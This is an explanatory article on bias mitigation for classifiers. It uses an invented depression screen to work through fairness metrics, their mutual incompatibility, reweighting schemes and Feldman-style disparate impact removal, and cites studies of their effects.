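# Debiasing methods for classifiers and their transfer from tabular health data to text

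## What does it mean for a classifier to be biased, and at which stages can that be changed?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories, such as emails that are spam or patients who probably have depression. It learns from training data, which are past cases for which someone has already recorded the right answer, called the label. Many classifiers make more errors for one group of people than for another, for example for men than for women, or for Black patients than for white patients. Debiasing methods, also called bias mitigation methods, are techniques for reducing these gaps.

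Researchers developed most of these methods on tables, where each row is a person and each column is a fact about them, such as age, income or blood pressure. Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022) surveyed 341 publications in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* and excluded work that used only text or images, because the existing literature dealt with tables. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025) reviewed 467 studies on fairness in medical AI in *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness*, and found that 239 used static tables and far fewer used text.

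Demand has meanwhile shifted towards classifiers that read text. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* (Bleuze, Fort and colleagues, 2026) identifies 201 studies that use language models to predict mental health conditions from text. Of these, 148 concern depressive disorders, and most use social media posts. *A fairness framework for natural language processing in substance use disorders* (Zhu, Mitragotri and Tamang, 2026) describes a similar interest in software that reads text to find patients at risk of overdose. Yet *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025) reports that most attempts to debias depression models have used health records and lifestyle data, and only a few have used language. Whether the methods tested on tabular data also work on text depends on what each one changes and which gap it closes.

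### One screen, two groups

Most classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1 that stands for the probability that the person has the condition. The program then flags as positive everyone whose score is above a cutoff, called the decision threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms.

To check a classifier for bias, we divide people into groups by a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or ethnicity. A group's base rate is the share of its members who actually have the condition.

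Take an invented depression screen for 1,000 people, 600 women and 400 men.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 600 | 400 |
| Depressed (base rate) | 120 (0.20) | 40 (0.10) |
| Depressed and flagged | 90 | 20 |
| Healthy and flagged | 96 | 36 |
| True positive rate (TPR) | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Share flagged | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Precision | 48% | 36% |

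The true positive rate is the share of depressed people whom the screen flags, 90 of 120 women and 20 of 40 men. Its complement, the false negative rate (FNR), is the share it misses, a quarter of the depressed women and half of the depressed men. The false positive rate is the share of healthy people whom it flags, 96 of 480 women and 36 of 360 men. Precision is the share of flagged people who are depressed.

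Plain accuracy would hide the problem, because the screen classifies 86% of men correctly and 79% of women. Men score higher only because most men in the sample are healthy and the screen correctly classifies most healthy men. Balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the true negative rate (one minus the FPR), corrects for this and is higher for women, at 0.775 against 0.70 for men.

### Four definitions of fair

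Demographic parity requires the screen to flag the same share of each group. Here it flags 14% of men and 31% of women. The disparate impact ratio is therefore 0.45 (14% divided by 31%), well below the 0.8 that some legal writers treat as a warning threshold.

Parity is an odd goal for a medical screen. A perfect screen would flag exactly the 120 depressed women and the 40 depressed men, which is 20% of women and 10% of men, and its ratio of 0.5 would fail too. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) makes this objection and adds that the definition doesn't restrict which people in each group are flagged. Picking 124 men at random would bring men up to 31% and achieve parity, but it would catch about 12 of the 40 depressed men, compared with 20 for the biased screen.

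Hardt and colleagues proposed two alternatives that take the true answer into account. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates. The screen's rates differ by 0.25, which is its equal opportunity gap. Equalized odds is stricter and also requires equal false positive rates, which differ by 0.10 for the screen. The screen misses depression more often in men and gives false alarms more often to healthy women.

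Which of these matters more depends on what happens after the classifier flags someone. In *Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction*, which covers four tabular datasets, Dang, Cascarano and colleagues (2024) chose equal opportunity because a person with a false alarm still sees a clinician, who can correct the mistake, while a person whom the screen misses may get no treatment. That choice seems right for a first screen in primary care. However, *From Biomedical Datasets to Fairness-Aware Recommendations* lists anxiety, unnecessary tests and wasted clinical resources among the harms of false alarms.

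Calibration requires a score to mean the same thing for women and men. If 100 women and 100 men each have a score of 0.3, about 30 people in each group should be depressed. If the only output is flag or no flag, calibration requires equal precision and equal rates of depression among the people without a flag. The invented screen comes close on the second requirement, since 7% of the women without a flag are depressed and 6% of the men. It fails on the first, because its precision is 48% for women and 36% for men. A doctor who knew this would take a flag more seriously for a woman than for a man.

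### Why a screen cannot satisfy all of them

Suppose an engineer adjusts the screen so that men have the same error rates as women. It now flags 30 of the 40 depressed men (0.75) and 72 of the 360 healthy men (0.20), so equalized odds holds. But only 30 of the 102 flagged men are depressed, a precision of 29%, while precision for women is still 48%. The adjustment has widened the precision gap from 13 points to 19.

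No cleverer repair would avoid this. Precision follows from the two error rates and the base rate:

precision / (1 − precision) = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [TPR / FPR]

When error rates are equal, the last factor, TPR / FPR, is 0.75 / 0.20 = 3.75 for both groups. The base rate factor is 0.25 for women and 0.11 for men, so the products differ, and so does precision. The screen can have equal precision and equal TPR for both groups, but then the FPRs must differ. It could raise only 32 false alarms among healthy men, an FPR of 9%, compared with 20% for women.

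Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived this relation to settle a public dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores US criminal defendants for their risk of reoffending. ProPublica had shown that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the developer, replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct for both groups. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. When base rates differ this much, a score with equal precision for both groups cannot also have equal error rates.

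Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for risk scores before any threshold is applied. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score for true cases in both groups, and the same average score for non-cases in both groups. All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

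The invented screen shows why. Calibration forces the average score in a group to equal its base rate, 0.20 for women and 0.10 for men. Let x be the average score of depressed people and y that of healthy people, the same for both sexes. Then 0.2x + 0.8y = 0.20 for women and 0.1x + 0.9y = 0.10 for men. The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, so every depressed person scores 1 and every healthy person scores 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can roughly meet all three conditions only if base rates are roughly equal or prediction is roughly perfect.

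Women are about twice as likely as men to develop depression during their lives, and three of the four datasets that Dang and colleagues used show a higher rate in women (the exception is a sample of French university students). Because of this difference in rates, a method can close the equal opportunity gap and open a gap in precision on the same patients. A claim that a method "reduced bias" therefore means little unless it specifies the measure.

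### The same abbreviation for different things

Papers name these measures inconsistently. Junias and colleagues report "EO", for equalized odds, but compute it as one minus the difference in TPR and leave out the FPR. This gives 0.75 on the invented screen, and the best value is 1. Dang and colleagues report "EOD", for equal opportunity difference, which is the lowest TPR minus the highest. This gives −0.25, and the best value is 0. Their separate "average odds difference" also includes the FPR and comes to −0.175. Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023), in *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems*, describe equalized odds as the differences in TPR and FPR, which researchers then add up (0.35) or average (0.175). *Detecting cognitive impairment and psychological well-being among older adults* uses an "equalized odds ratio" instead of a difference. Readers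 therefore can't compare "EO" figures from different papers without checking the formulas.

In *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) counted 63 fairness measures relevant to clinical prediction, many of them overlapping. They advise against combining equalized odds into a single number, because it doesn't show which kind of error differs between groups. Most of the measures also depend on a threshold that may have no clinical rationale.

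Their complaint about missing confidence intervals deserves more attention than it gets. The invented screen has only 40 depressed men, so a standard 95% interval for its equal opportunity gap of 0.25 runs from about 0.08 to 0.42. A method that appears to cut the gap from 0.25 to 0.15 on a sample this size may have had no effect.

### Where a gap comes from

Sometimes the training data include too few people from a group. The interview dataset that Junias and colleagues used has three Hispanic participants with depression. A statistical correction can give those three more weight during training, so that the classifier does not fit larger groups at their expense, but it adds no information about other Hispanic people with depression, whereas collecting more data from them would.

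Bias can also come from different base rates, and corrections work best on this source. A program trained on the invented sample will learn that women are depressed more often and will tend to score them higher. Whether to correct this depends on why the rates differ. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023), an essay on medical imaging, gives two contrasting cases. Older people really do get Alzheimer's disease more often, so forcing a program to ignore age would make its predictions worse. In a set of skin images, however, disease rates may differ by race only because some patients never reach a dermatologist. In that case, resampling the data to even out the rates is sound in theory.

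Biased labels are a harder problem. Matos and colleagues describe the best-known case, an American program meant to predict patients' health needs but trained on their health costs. Black patients had poorer access to care and hence lower costs, so the program underestimated their needs. The bias shrank when researchers used the number of active chronic conditions as the label instead, according to *Deconstructing demographic bias in speech-based machine learning models for digital health*.

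Depression labels often come from questionnaires, which can cause a similar problem. Suppose 20 more of the 400 men are depressed but denied it on the form, and the screen flagged two of them. Its real TPR for men is then 22 of 60, or 0.37, and the real gap is 0.38, but the recorded gap is still 0.25. A correction based on the recorded labels can bring the recorded gap to zero while leaving much of the real one. The usual check will not reveal the remaining gap, because the test data have the same false labels as the training data. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) raised this problem about a study of chest X-rays in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*.

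Finally, the same feature can mean different things in different groups. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) gives the example that if doctors diagnose one group later, the same disease will look more severe on that group's X-rays. In language, frequent use of "I" and "me" is a known marker of depression, but Junias and colleagues note that how well it works depends on the speaker's race. Jones and colleagues doubt that any general method can correct unfair differences of this kind without better data. Where the difference is natural, the condition may just be harder to detect in one group, so a remaining gap between groups does not prove that the algorithm is bad.

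The data alone cannot show which of these explanations is correct. A table would show the same base rates, 20% for women and 10% for men, whether women suffer more depression or men admit to less of it. Jones and colleagues argue that one can always construct opposing causal accounts that fit the same dataset, and Hardt and colleagues proved a related limit for every test that uses only predictions, labels and group membership. Someone who knows the patients and the clinic has to decide which explanation is right before a correction makes sense.

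### Three places to intervene

Pre-processing changes the training data before the program learns from them, for instance by reweighting, which gives examples different weights according to their group and label. It needs access to the data but works with any learning algorithm. Hardt and colleagues point out that the crudest version, deleting the protected attribute, is ineffective because the attribute can be inferred from other features. In-processing changes the training procedure, so it needs control over training. Post-processing changes only the outputs of the finished model, for instance by using a separate threshold for men. A hospital that has bought a finished model can still do this if it has access to the scores and knows each patient's group.

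In-processing is the most common approach in research. Hort and colleagues counted 212 publications that used it, 123 that used pre-processing and 56 that used post-processing, with some using more than one. Of the 267 clinical studies in Liu and colleagues' review that tried to reduce bias, 176 used in-processing, 96 pre-processing and 31 post-processing. No study in that review involving generative AI or large language models used post-processing, although it is the only approach that does not require retraining the model.

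## How does reweighting by group and label work?

Reweighting changes how much each training record counts without changing the record itself. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) sets out the standard version, called "reweighing", as a less intrusive alternative to "massaging", another of their methods, which changes labels. On the invented depression screen, massaging would relabel 24 healthy men as depressed and 24 depressed women as healthy, so that both groups had the same base rate. Few clinics would accept rewritten diagnoses, but weighting the records achieves the same balance without changing any labels.

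Each person gets a weight that depends only on their group g and label y:

w(g, y) = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

Here P(g) is the share of people in the group, P(y) is the share with the label, and P(g, y) is the share with both. The numerator is the share that would have both if group and label were independent. Men make up 40% of the sample and 16% of the sample is depressed, so if the two were independent, depressed men would be 6.4% of the sample. They are actually 4%, so each depressed man gets a weight of 6.4 / 4 = 1.6.

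| | People | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed women | 120 | 0.80 | 96 |
| Depressed men | 40 | 1.60 | 64 |
| Healthy women | 480 | 1.05 | 504 |
| Healthy men | 360 | 0.93 | 336 |

After weighting, 96 of 600 women and 64 of 400 men are depressed, which is 16% in both groups. Weighting equalizes the rates in any dataset because multiplying a combination's share P(g, y) by its weight gives P(g) × P(y), so group and label become independent. Liang, Hsieh and Lee (2024), in *A refined reweighing technique for nondiscriminatory classification*, show that the weighted rate of each label within a group always equals the rate in the whole sample. Weighting doesn't change the size of each group or the total number of depressed people.

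The weights take effect during training. A classifier learns by reducing its loss, a number that grows as its scores move away from the correct labels. Ordinary training averages the loss over all examples. With weights, the quantity to minimise becomes, in the form that Hu, Xu and colleagues (2023) give in *Boosting Fair Classifier Generalization through Adaptive Priority Reweighing*,

(1/n) × Σ wᵢ × L(yᵢ, scoreᵢ)

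where n is the number of examples and L is the loss on one of them. Under the usual logarithmic loss, a depressed person with a score of 0.2 adds −ln(0.2), or 1.61. With the weights, that person adds 2.58 if he is a man and 1.29 if she is a woman. The same mistake now costs twice as much for a depressed man, so training pushes men's scores up.

### Reweighting as a pair of thresholds

Suppose that the classifier is ideal, meaning that it learns the true probability of depression for every combination of features, and that sex is one of those features. Among men with a given set of symptoms, each depressed man now counts 1.6 times and each healthy man 0.93 times. The odds of depression (the probability of having it divided by the probability of not having it) therefore change by a fixed factor:

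new odds = old odds × w(g, 1) / w(g, 0)

where 1 stands for depressed and 0 for healthy. The factor is 1.71 for men and 0.76 for women. Take a man and a woman who each have a 45% chance of being depressed. An ordinary classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would flag neither. After reweighting, the man's score is 0.58 and the woman's is 0.38, so the classifier flags only him.

A new score of 0.5 corresponds to an original probability of w(g, 0) / [w(g, 0) + w(g, 1)], which is 0.37 for men and 0.57 for women. Applying those two thresholds to the ordinary classifier would flag exactly the same people without retraining. For an ideal classifier that knows each person's group, reweighting is therefore equivalent to threshold adaptation.

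*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proved the underlying theorem, which links the proportion of negative examples in the training data to the best decision when one kind of error is worse than the other. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) extended the idea to groups. It showed that for several common fairness measures, the most accurate classifier that keeps the gap between groups within a chosen limit uses one threshold per group. Ordinary training can reproduce that classifier if the training data contain the right proportion of each combination of group and label.

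Kamiran and Calders's weights produce only one pair of thresholds, which depends only on the base rates. This pair may not be the best one even for demographic parity, the goal they designed the method for. In Zeng and colleagues' formula for two groups, the distance of each group's threshold from 0.5 is inversely proportional to the group's size. If the threshold for women is 0.57, the one for men should be 0.40 rather than the 0.37 that the weights produce.

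A more serious problem for a medical screen is that the weights don't depend on who gets the wrong result. They make it easier to flag people in the group with the lower base rate. This helps on the invented screen, because men have both the lower base rate and the lower TPR. If the screen instead missed a larger share of depressed women than of depressed men, the same weights would widen the equal opportunity gap. The new scores are also no longer calibrated, since a man with a 45% chance of depression now scores 0.58.

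### When the classifier does not know the group

Reweighting matches thresholds only when the classifier takes the group as an input, which Kamiran and Calders hoped to avoid. They thought it contradictory to use sex or ethnicity in a decision that should not depend on it, and they warned of legal trouble over "reverse discrimination". Their method therefore uses the protected attribute to calculate the weights and then, ideally, leaves it out of the predictions. Deleting the attribute without reweighting does much less to reduce the gap between groups. When they trained a decision tree to predict high incomes from census data, it labelled a larger share of men than women as high earners. The difference was 16.5 percentage points with sex as an input and 16.7 points without it.

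Without the group as an input, the ideal classifier can only learn an average over the men and women who share the same features:

new odds = old odds × (average weight of depressed people with these features) / (average weight of healthy people with these features)

If the features don't help predict sex once the label is known, both averages are 1 and the weights have no effect. Suppose instead that 80% of the people with a certain set of answers are men, among both the depressed and the healthy. The factor is then 1.5, and the equivalent threshold falls to 0.40 for everyone who gave those answers, including women. If only 20% are men, the threshold rises to 0.52 for everyone who gave those answers. Reweighting therefore makes the classifier slightly less likely to flag a depressed man whose answers resemble those of most women, although the weights were meant to help men.

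Some variation of this kind is unavoidable. Yang, Huang and Chang (2025) proved in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* that when the classifier can't use the group, the best fair rule has a threshold that differs from person to person, depending on how probable each combination of group and label is given that person's features. The standard weights only approximate such a rule. Zeng and colleagues add that balanced training data don't guarantee balanced results, because features still differ between groups in new data. Liang and colleagues try to reduce this problem by letting the weights depend on the other features too. They also add a setting, absent from the original method, that controls how much accuracy to give up for parity.

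### When the classifier is not ideal

*Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* describes shifting the threshold as a common heuristic, because in practice the true probabilities are unknown and classifiers only estimate them. With an imperfect classifier, reweighting the data and shifting the threshold can give quite different results.

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. Suppose that poor sleep is the better sign of depression in women and irritability is the better sign in men. Without separate terms for each sex, a logistic regression uses the same numbers for both, so they are a compromise. Giving depressed men more weight in training raises the number for irritability relative to the one for poor sleep, which changes how the classifier ranks patients within each sex. Separate thresholds leave that ranking unchanged. The ability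 to change it is the best argument for reweighting over thresholds, though the new ranking may well be worse for women.

Reweighting has little effect on some classifiers. Elkan argued that changing the balance of positive and negative examples barely affects standard Bayesian and decision tree methods, and weights can have almost no effect on large neural networks. Another weakness, according to Hu and colleagues, is that giving everyone in a subgroup the same weight leaves many cases close to the decision boundary, so a small difference between the training data and new data can reopen the gap between groups. Their method recalculates the weights from the classifier's predictions during training and gives extra weight to cases near the boundary.

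### Other ways to balance the data

"Balanced training" can refer to several schemes with different effects. *Balancing out Bias* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) gives formulas for the main ones. The table applies them to the invented screen, with D for depressed and H for healthy. The last column gives the equivalent thresholds for an ideal classifier that has sex as an input.

| What the weights equalise | Formula for two groups | Women D / H | Men D / H | Thresholds, women / men |
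|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates (Kamiran and Calders) | P(g)P(y) / P(g, y) | 0.80 / 1.05 | 1.60 / 0.93 | 0.57 / 0.37 |
| Group sizes | 1 / 2P(g) | 0.83 / 0.83 | 1.25 / 1.25 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| Groups within each label | P(y) / 2P(g, y) | 0.67 / 0.88 | 2.00 / 1.17 | 0.57 / 0.37 |
| Groups within the positive label only | P(y) / 2P(g, y) if positive, otherwise 1 | 0.67 / 1.00 | 2.00 / 1.00 | 0.60 / 0.33 |
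| All combinations of group and label | 1 / 4P(g, y) | 2.08 / 0.52 | 6.25 / 0.69 | 0.20 / 0.10 |

Equalising group sizes leaves the base rates at 20% and 10%, so it doesn't move the thresholds. It can still help an imperfect classifier that fits the larger group better by fitting the smaller one worse. Han and colleagues note that it does not address the link between group and label, and so does not achieve equal opportunity.

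Equalising the groups within each label gives the same thresholds as Kamiran and Calders's weights. The only difference is that men as a whole now count as much as women, which again matters only for an imperfect classifier. Han and colleagues, aiming for equal opportunity, propose balancing the groups only within the positive label, which moves the thresholds further apart. With more than two labels, their formula balances the groups within each label.

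Making all four combinations equally common is much more drastic. It raises both base rates to 50% and lowers each group's threshold to its original base rate, so the classifier would flag any man with more than a 10% chance of depression and any woman with more than a 20% chance. That might suit a first screen where missed cases are the main worry, but most of the change comes from flagging more people of both sexes. It also counts each of the 40 depressed men 12 times as much as a healthy woman, so the result depends heavily on those men. Han and colleagues warn that this scheme is very sensitive to the size of minority groups.

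### Resampling instead of weighting

Some learning algorithms can't use weights. For these, Kamiran and Calders draw a new training set in which each combination of group and label appears as often as its weight requires. For the invented screen, this means drawing 96 times from the 120 depressed women and 64 times from the 40 depressed men, with repeats allowed, and resampling the healthy people in the same way. On average, this has the same effect on the loss as using weights, but it randomly repeats some people and leaves others out.

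A variant called preferential sampling relies less on random selection. It uses a preliminary classifier to rank everyone, then duplicates or removes the people closest to the decision boundary, where Kamiran and Calders expect past discrimination to have had the most effect. For a decision tree trained on the census data with sex as an input, the method reduced the gap between men's and women's positive prediction rates from 16.5 to 3.3 percentage points. Accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%.

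Han and colleagues describe down-sampling, which only removes records. To make all four combinations of group and label the same size, it would cut each to 40, the number of depressed men, and discard 840 of the 1,000 records. Balancing the groups within each label would keep 800. Duplicating records instead would avoid discarding any.

### When base rates really differ

All of the schemes that change the thresholds treat the link between group and label as something to remove or reduce. Kamiran and Calders had in mind cases where the link is illegitimate, such as hiring records from companies that favoured white men. In their medical example, several researchers survey patients at different hospitals, and one is quicker than the others to diagnose anxiety. A classifier trained on the combined data would learn that patients in that researcher's region are more anxious. Making the regions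 equal is sensible if the labelling is the more likely explanation for the difference.

They also admitted that their constraint is often too strong. If more men than women have had several car accidents, an insurer may reasonably turn away more men on those grounds. The same problem arises when disease rates differ. If women really are depressed twice as often as men, the weights train the classifier as if both had the same rate of depression.

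Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, measured what happens then by simulating patients whose labels they knew were correct. Group A made up either 20% or 50% of the sample. Its true prevalence was 7%, 10% or 13.5%, and group B's was always 10%. For each of the six conditions, they generated 3,000 datasets of 10,000 patients, trained classifiers on 70% of each with and without Kamiran and Calders's weights, and tested on the rest. The classifiers used the group and three features unrelated to it as inputs, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.5.

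The weights changed almost nothing when prevalence was equal across groups. When prevalence differed, they narrowed the gaps between groups, as their supporters expect. With logistic regression, the gap in the share flagged roughly halved. The gap in FNR, which is the same size as the equal opportunity gap, fell from 15.8 to 2.6 percentage points when group A was the healthier minority and from 10.3 to 2.1 points when it was the sicker one.

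Part of this improvement came from missing more cases in the group with the higher prevalence:

| Size of the higher-prevalence group | Rise in its FNR (percentage points) | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members | Share of the narrowing due to this rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the sample | 6.1 | 82 | 74% |
| 50% | 3.6 to 5.3 | 48 to 53 | 42% |
| 80% | 2.0 | 20 | 15% |

When the sicker group was a minority, its false negative rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, and this increase accounted for about three quarters of the apparent narrowing of the gap between groups. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points in every condition, so a hospital that checked only accuracy and the gap would think reweighting had improved fairness without doing any harm.

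The formula for the odds shows why reweighting shifts the equivalent threshold more for small groups. The weights pull each group towards the overall base rate, which a large group largely determines. For example, if a veterans' clinic screens 900 men and 100 women for depression, with the same base rates as before, the overall rate is 11% and the equivalent threshold for women rises from 0.57 to 0.67.

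The study's figures also imply that reweighting hardly changed the total number of missed cases. When the minority was sicker, reweighting added about 16 missed cases in the minority and prevented about 17 in the majority for every 10,000 patients across both groups. When the minority was healthier, it shifted about 16 missed cases from the minority to the majority. The shifts were similar in size, but the additional missed cases were spread over 2,000 people when the minority was sicker and 8,000 when it was healthier. Whether that is unfair depends partly on whether one counts patients or compares risks, but it's hard to see why a small, sicker group should give up diagnoses to a larger, healthier one.

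The pattern held for five other classifiers, including a random forest and a small neural network. When the minority was sicker, the rise in FNR ranged from 3.9 to 6.2 points across all six classifiers. The problem was clearest in the decision tree, whose FNRs in that condition were only 0.3 points apart before reweighting. The weights created a gap of 4.3 points in the opposite direction.

These numbers won't carry over directly to a real clinic. The simulated task was easy (logistic regression ranked a random sick patient above a random healthy one 96% of the time), and the researchers tried only one threshold. Because the other features were unrelated to the group, the study also can't show what happens when the group is not an input and the weights act through features correlated with it. Ionescu and colleagues suggest separate thresholds when the aim is equal error rates, but did not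 test them.

### When the records undercount one group

Their warning does not apply when a minority's recorded rate of disease is lower than its true rate. This may be the case for postpartum depression in the United States, where women from ethnic minorities are less likely to be screened or treated. Reweighting would then raise their predicted risk, which may partly correct the error. Reweighting for postpartum depression can therefore help or harm, depending on whether the minority's higher rate appears in the records.

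Even then, the correction is accurate only if the true rates are equal. Suppose again that 20 of the men in the invented sample are depressed but denied it on the questionnaire, so the true rate for men is 15% instead of 10%. The weights raise the men's rate to 16%, which is nearly right, but they also lower the women's rate from a correct 20% to 16%.

This happens because Kamiran and Calders chose to keep the overall share of positive labels constant. They were thinking of banks and universities, which have a limited number of loans or places to give. A depression screen doesn't have to find fewer women to find more men. A weight of 1.6 for depressed men and 1 for everyone else would bring men to 15% and leave women at 20%. However, choosing that weight requires an estimate of the true rate from outside the data, for example from clinical interviews with a sample of the men. The 20 men would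 also still be labeled "healthy" in the training data, so the extra weight would help to find men like them only if they resemble the 40 who reported being depressed.

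## How does disparate impact removal change the data?

Disparate impact removal, unlike reweighting, changes the records. It keeps the labels but changes features such as income or hours of exercise so that each has the same distribution in every group. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues designed the method in *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) to meet a standard from US employment law.

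### The four-fifths rule

A hiring procedure has a disparate impact if it looks neutral but turns away one group much more often than another. The doctrine goes back to 1971, when the US Supreme Court stopped Duke Power from hiring on the basis of high school diplomas and intelligence tests, because both were closely correlated with race. Under later federal guidelines, a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013). Such a gap isn't illegal in itself, since the employer can argue that the business needs the procedure.

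The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency behind the rule, plans to rescind parts of these guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026, according to the National Law Review. But the 0.8 cutoff is used well beyond employment law. MathWorks' *disparateImpactRemover*, the manual page for a software version of the method, calls the cutoff the industry standard.

Whether a medical screen passes depends on which outcome counts as being selected. If a flag is a benefit that leads to treatment, the invented depression screen fails, with a ratio of 0.45. If a flag is a burden, for instance because an insurer will see it, the favourable outcome is no flag. The screen leaves 69% of women and 86% of men unflagged, so the ratio is 0.80 and it just passes.

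### Disparate impact means that the features reveal the group

Feldman and colleagues wanted to check a dataset without seeing the algorithm that would use it, because a company may want to keep its algorithm secret. They reasoned that if nobody can work out a person's group from the features, no classifier that uses only those features can favour one group.

They measured this with the balanced error rate. For a program that guesses people's sex, this is the average of the share of women it takes for men and the share of men it takes for women. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect guessing gives 0.

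Any classifier with a disparate impact can serve as such a program. Suppose someone guesses that everyone the invented screen flags is a woman and everyone else is a man. The guess is wrong for 69% of women and 14% of men, so the balanced error rate is 0.415, which is better than chance.

The general result follows from the same calculation. Let β be the share flagged in the group with fewer flags. At a ratio of exactly 0.8, the share in the other group is β / 0.8, or 1.25β, and so

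balanced error rate = (1 + β − 1.25β) / 2 = 1/2 − β/8

A lower ratio makes sex even easier to guess. With β at 14%, the limit is 0.4825. If the best possible program for guessing sex has an error rate above that, no classifier that flags at least 14% of men can fail the four-fifths rule by flagging too few of them.

This guarantee is hard to use when a classifier flags few people. At a β of 4%, the limit is 0.495, and an auditor would need a very large sample to tell that from coin tossing. The auditor also can't try every possible program, and a better one may find a pattern that the others missed. Feldman and colleagues present this as an advantage, because progress in machine learning makes hidden bias more likely but also makes the test more sensitive.

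### The repair, step by step

If a dataset fails the test, the repair changes one numerical feature at a time. It first finds each person's rank within their own group. It then replaces the person's value with a common value for that rank, which is the same in every group. In symbols, for a person in group g with value x,

repaired x = F_m⁻¹(F_g(x))

where F_g turns a value into a rank within the group and F_m⁻¹ turns a rank into the common value.

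Take the weekly hours of exercise of five women and five men, with the midpoint as the common value.

| Rank within group | Women | Men | Full repair, both | Half repair, women | Half repair, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Second | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Middle | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Fourth | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Highest | 5 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 8 |

After full repair, the hours contain no information about sex. Partial repair moves each value only part of the way:

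new x = (1 − λ)x + λ × (repaired x)

Here λ runs from 0 (no repair) to 1 (full repair). At λ = 0.5, the middle woman moves from 3 hours to 3.5, and the gap at every rank halves. Feldman and colleagues also describe a version that moves people through the values in the data instead of along the number line. This version can reverse the order of two people in the same group, but it gave similar results in their experiments.

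In the original method, the common value at each rank is the median of the groups' values. (One formula in the paper has the maximum instead, but the lemma and the proof use the median.) With three groups, the group in the middle at a given rank keeps its value. The median minimises the total distance that the groups' distributions have to move. With two groups, any value between the two groups' values gives the same total, and the midpoint splits the movement evenly.

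MathWorks uses the median too. AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, passes the repair to a separate package called BlackBoxAuditing, so its users need to check the rule there. A program that took the lower of two values instead of the median would leave the women in the example unchanged and move the men the whole way to the women's values.

### What the repair keeps and what it loses

The repair keeps the order of values within each group. The most active woman still has the highest value among women, so a classifier can still learn whether less active women are depressed more often.

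After disparate impact removal, values can no longer be compared between groups. For example, a woman and a man who both exercise for 5 hours a week may be recorded as exercising for 7 and 4 hours. If each hour protects both sexes equally, the classifier will underestimate the woman's risk of depression and overestimate the man's. If women are depressed more often partly because they exercise less, the repaired data will no longer show that either.

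For some features, however, rank within the group is more informative than the raw value. Healthy women have less haemoglobin than healthy men, so doctors use a lower cutoff to diagnose anaemia in women. Repairing haemoglobin by sex has roughly the same effect as using that lower cutoff. The method treats exercise and haemoglobin alike, so someone has to decide for each feature whether the classifier should ignore the difference between groups.

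Even a repair that hid the group completely would achieve only demographic parity, not equal error rates. Suppose a repaired screen flags 24% of each sex, 144 women and 96 men, and catches three quarters of the depressed people of each sex. It then raises 54 false alarms among 480 healthy women (11%) and 66 among 360 healthy men (18%). When base rates differ, a screen that flags equal shares of both groups can satisfy equalized odds only if it flags depressed and healthy people at the same rate, which would make it useless.

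The loss of accuracy varies widely. When Feldman and colleagues repaired census records of 48,842 people by sex and used them to predict high incomes, balanced accuracy fell from about 74% to 72%. When they repaired 1,000 German credit records by age, with 25 as the dividing line, it fell from about 72% to 50%, no better than guessing. Both datasets failed the four-fifths rule before the repair and passed it afterwards. On the census data, repairing by sex and race together reduced accuracy about as much as the more damaging of the two separate repairs, probably because the dataset was large enough to leave many people in each subgroup.

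These figures do not count the features lost before the repair. The method can only repair features whose values have a natural order, so the researchers first deleted all the others. In health records, that would mean losing features such as marital status or type of medication. If these were left in unrepaired, a classifier could infer the group from them.

### The group must be known for every new patient

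Suppose a new patient reports 4 hours of exercise. The repaired value is 5 for a woman and 3 for a man, so the screen needs the patient's sex to repair the answer. New answers must be repaired because, as MathWorks warns, a classifier trained on repaired values gives inaccurate predictions on raw ones. Reweighting, by contrast, needs the group only during training.

MathWorks's function stores the conversion from the training data and applies it to new people. AIF360's version recalculates the ranks for each dataset, so it cannot rank a new patient without data from others. According to its documentation, it transforms test data the same way as training data only if each group's features have the same distribution in both.

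This requirement is hard to reconcile with the method's legal purpose. An employer barred from using race in a decision would give the same test score different values depending on the applicant's race. Feldman and colleagues point to a similar circularity in *Ricci v. DeStefano*. An employer set aside the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of its disparate impact, and the Supreme Court found that this discriminated against the majority.

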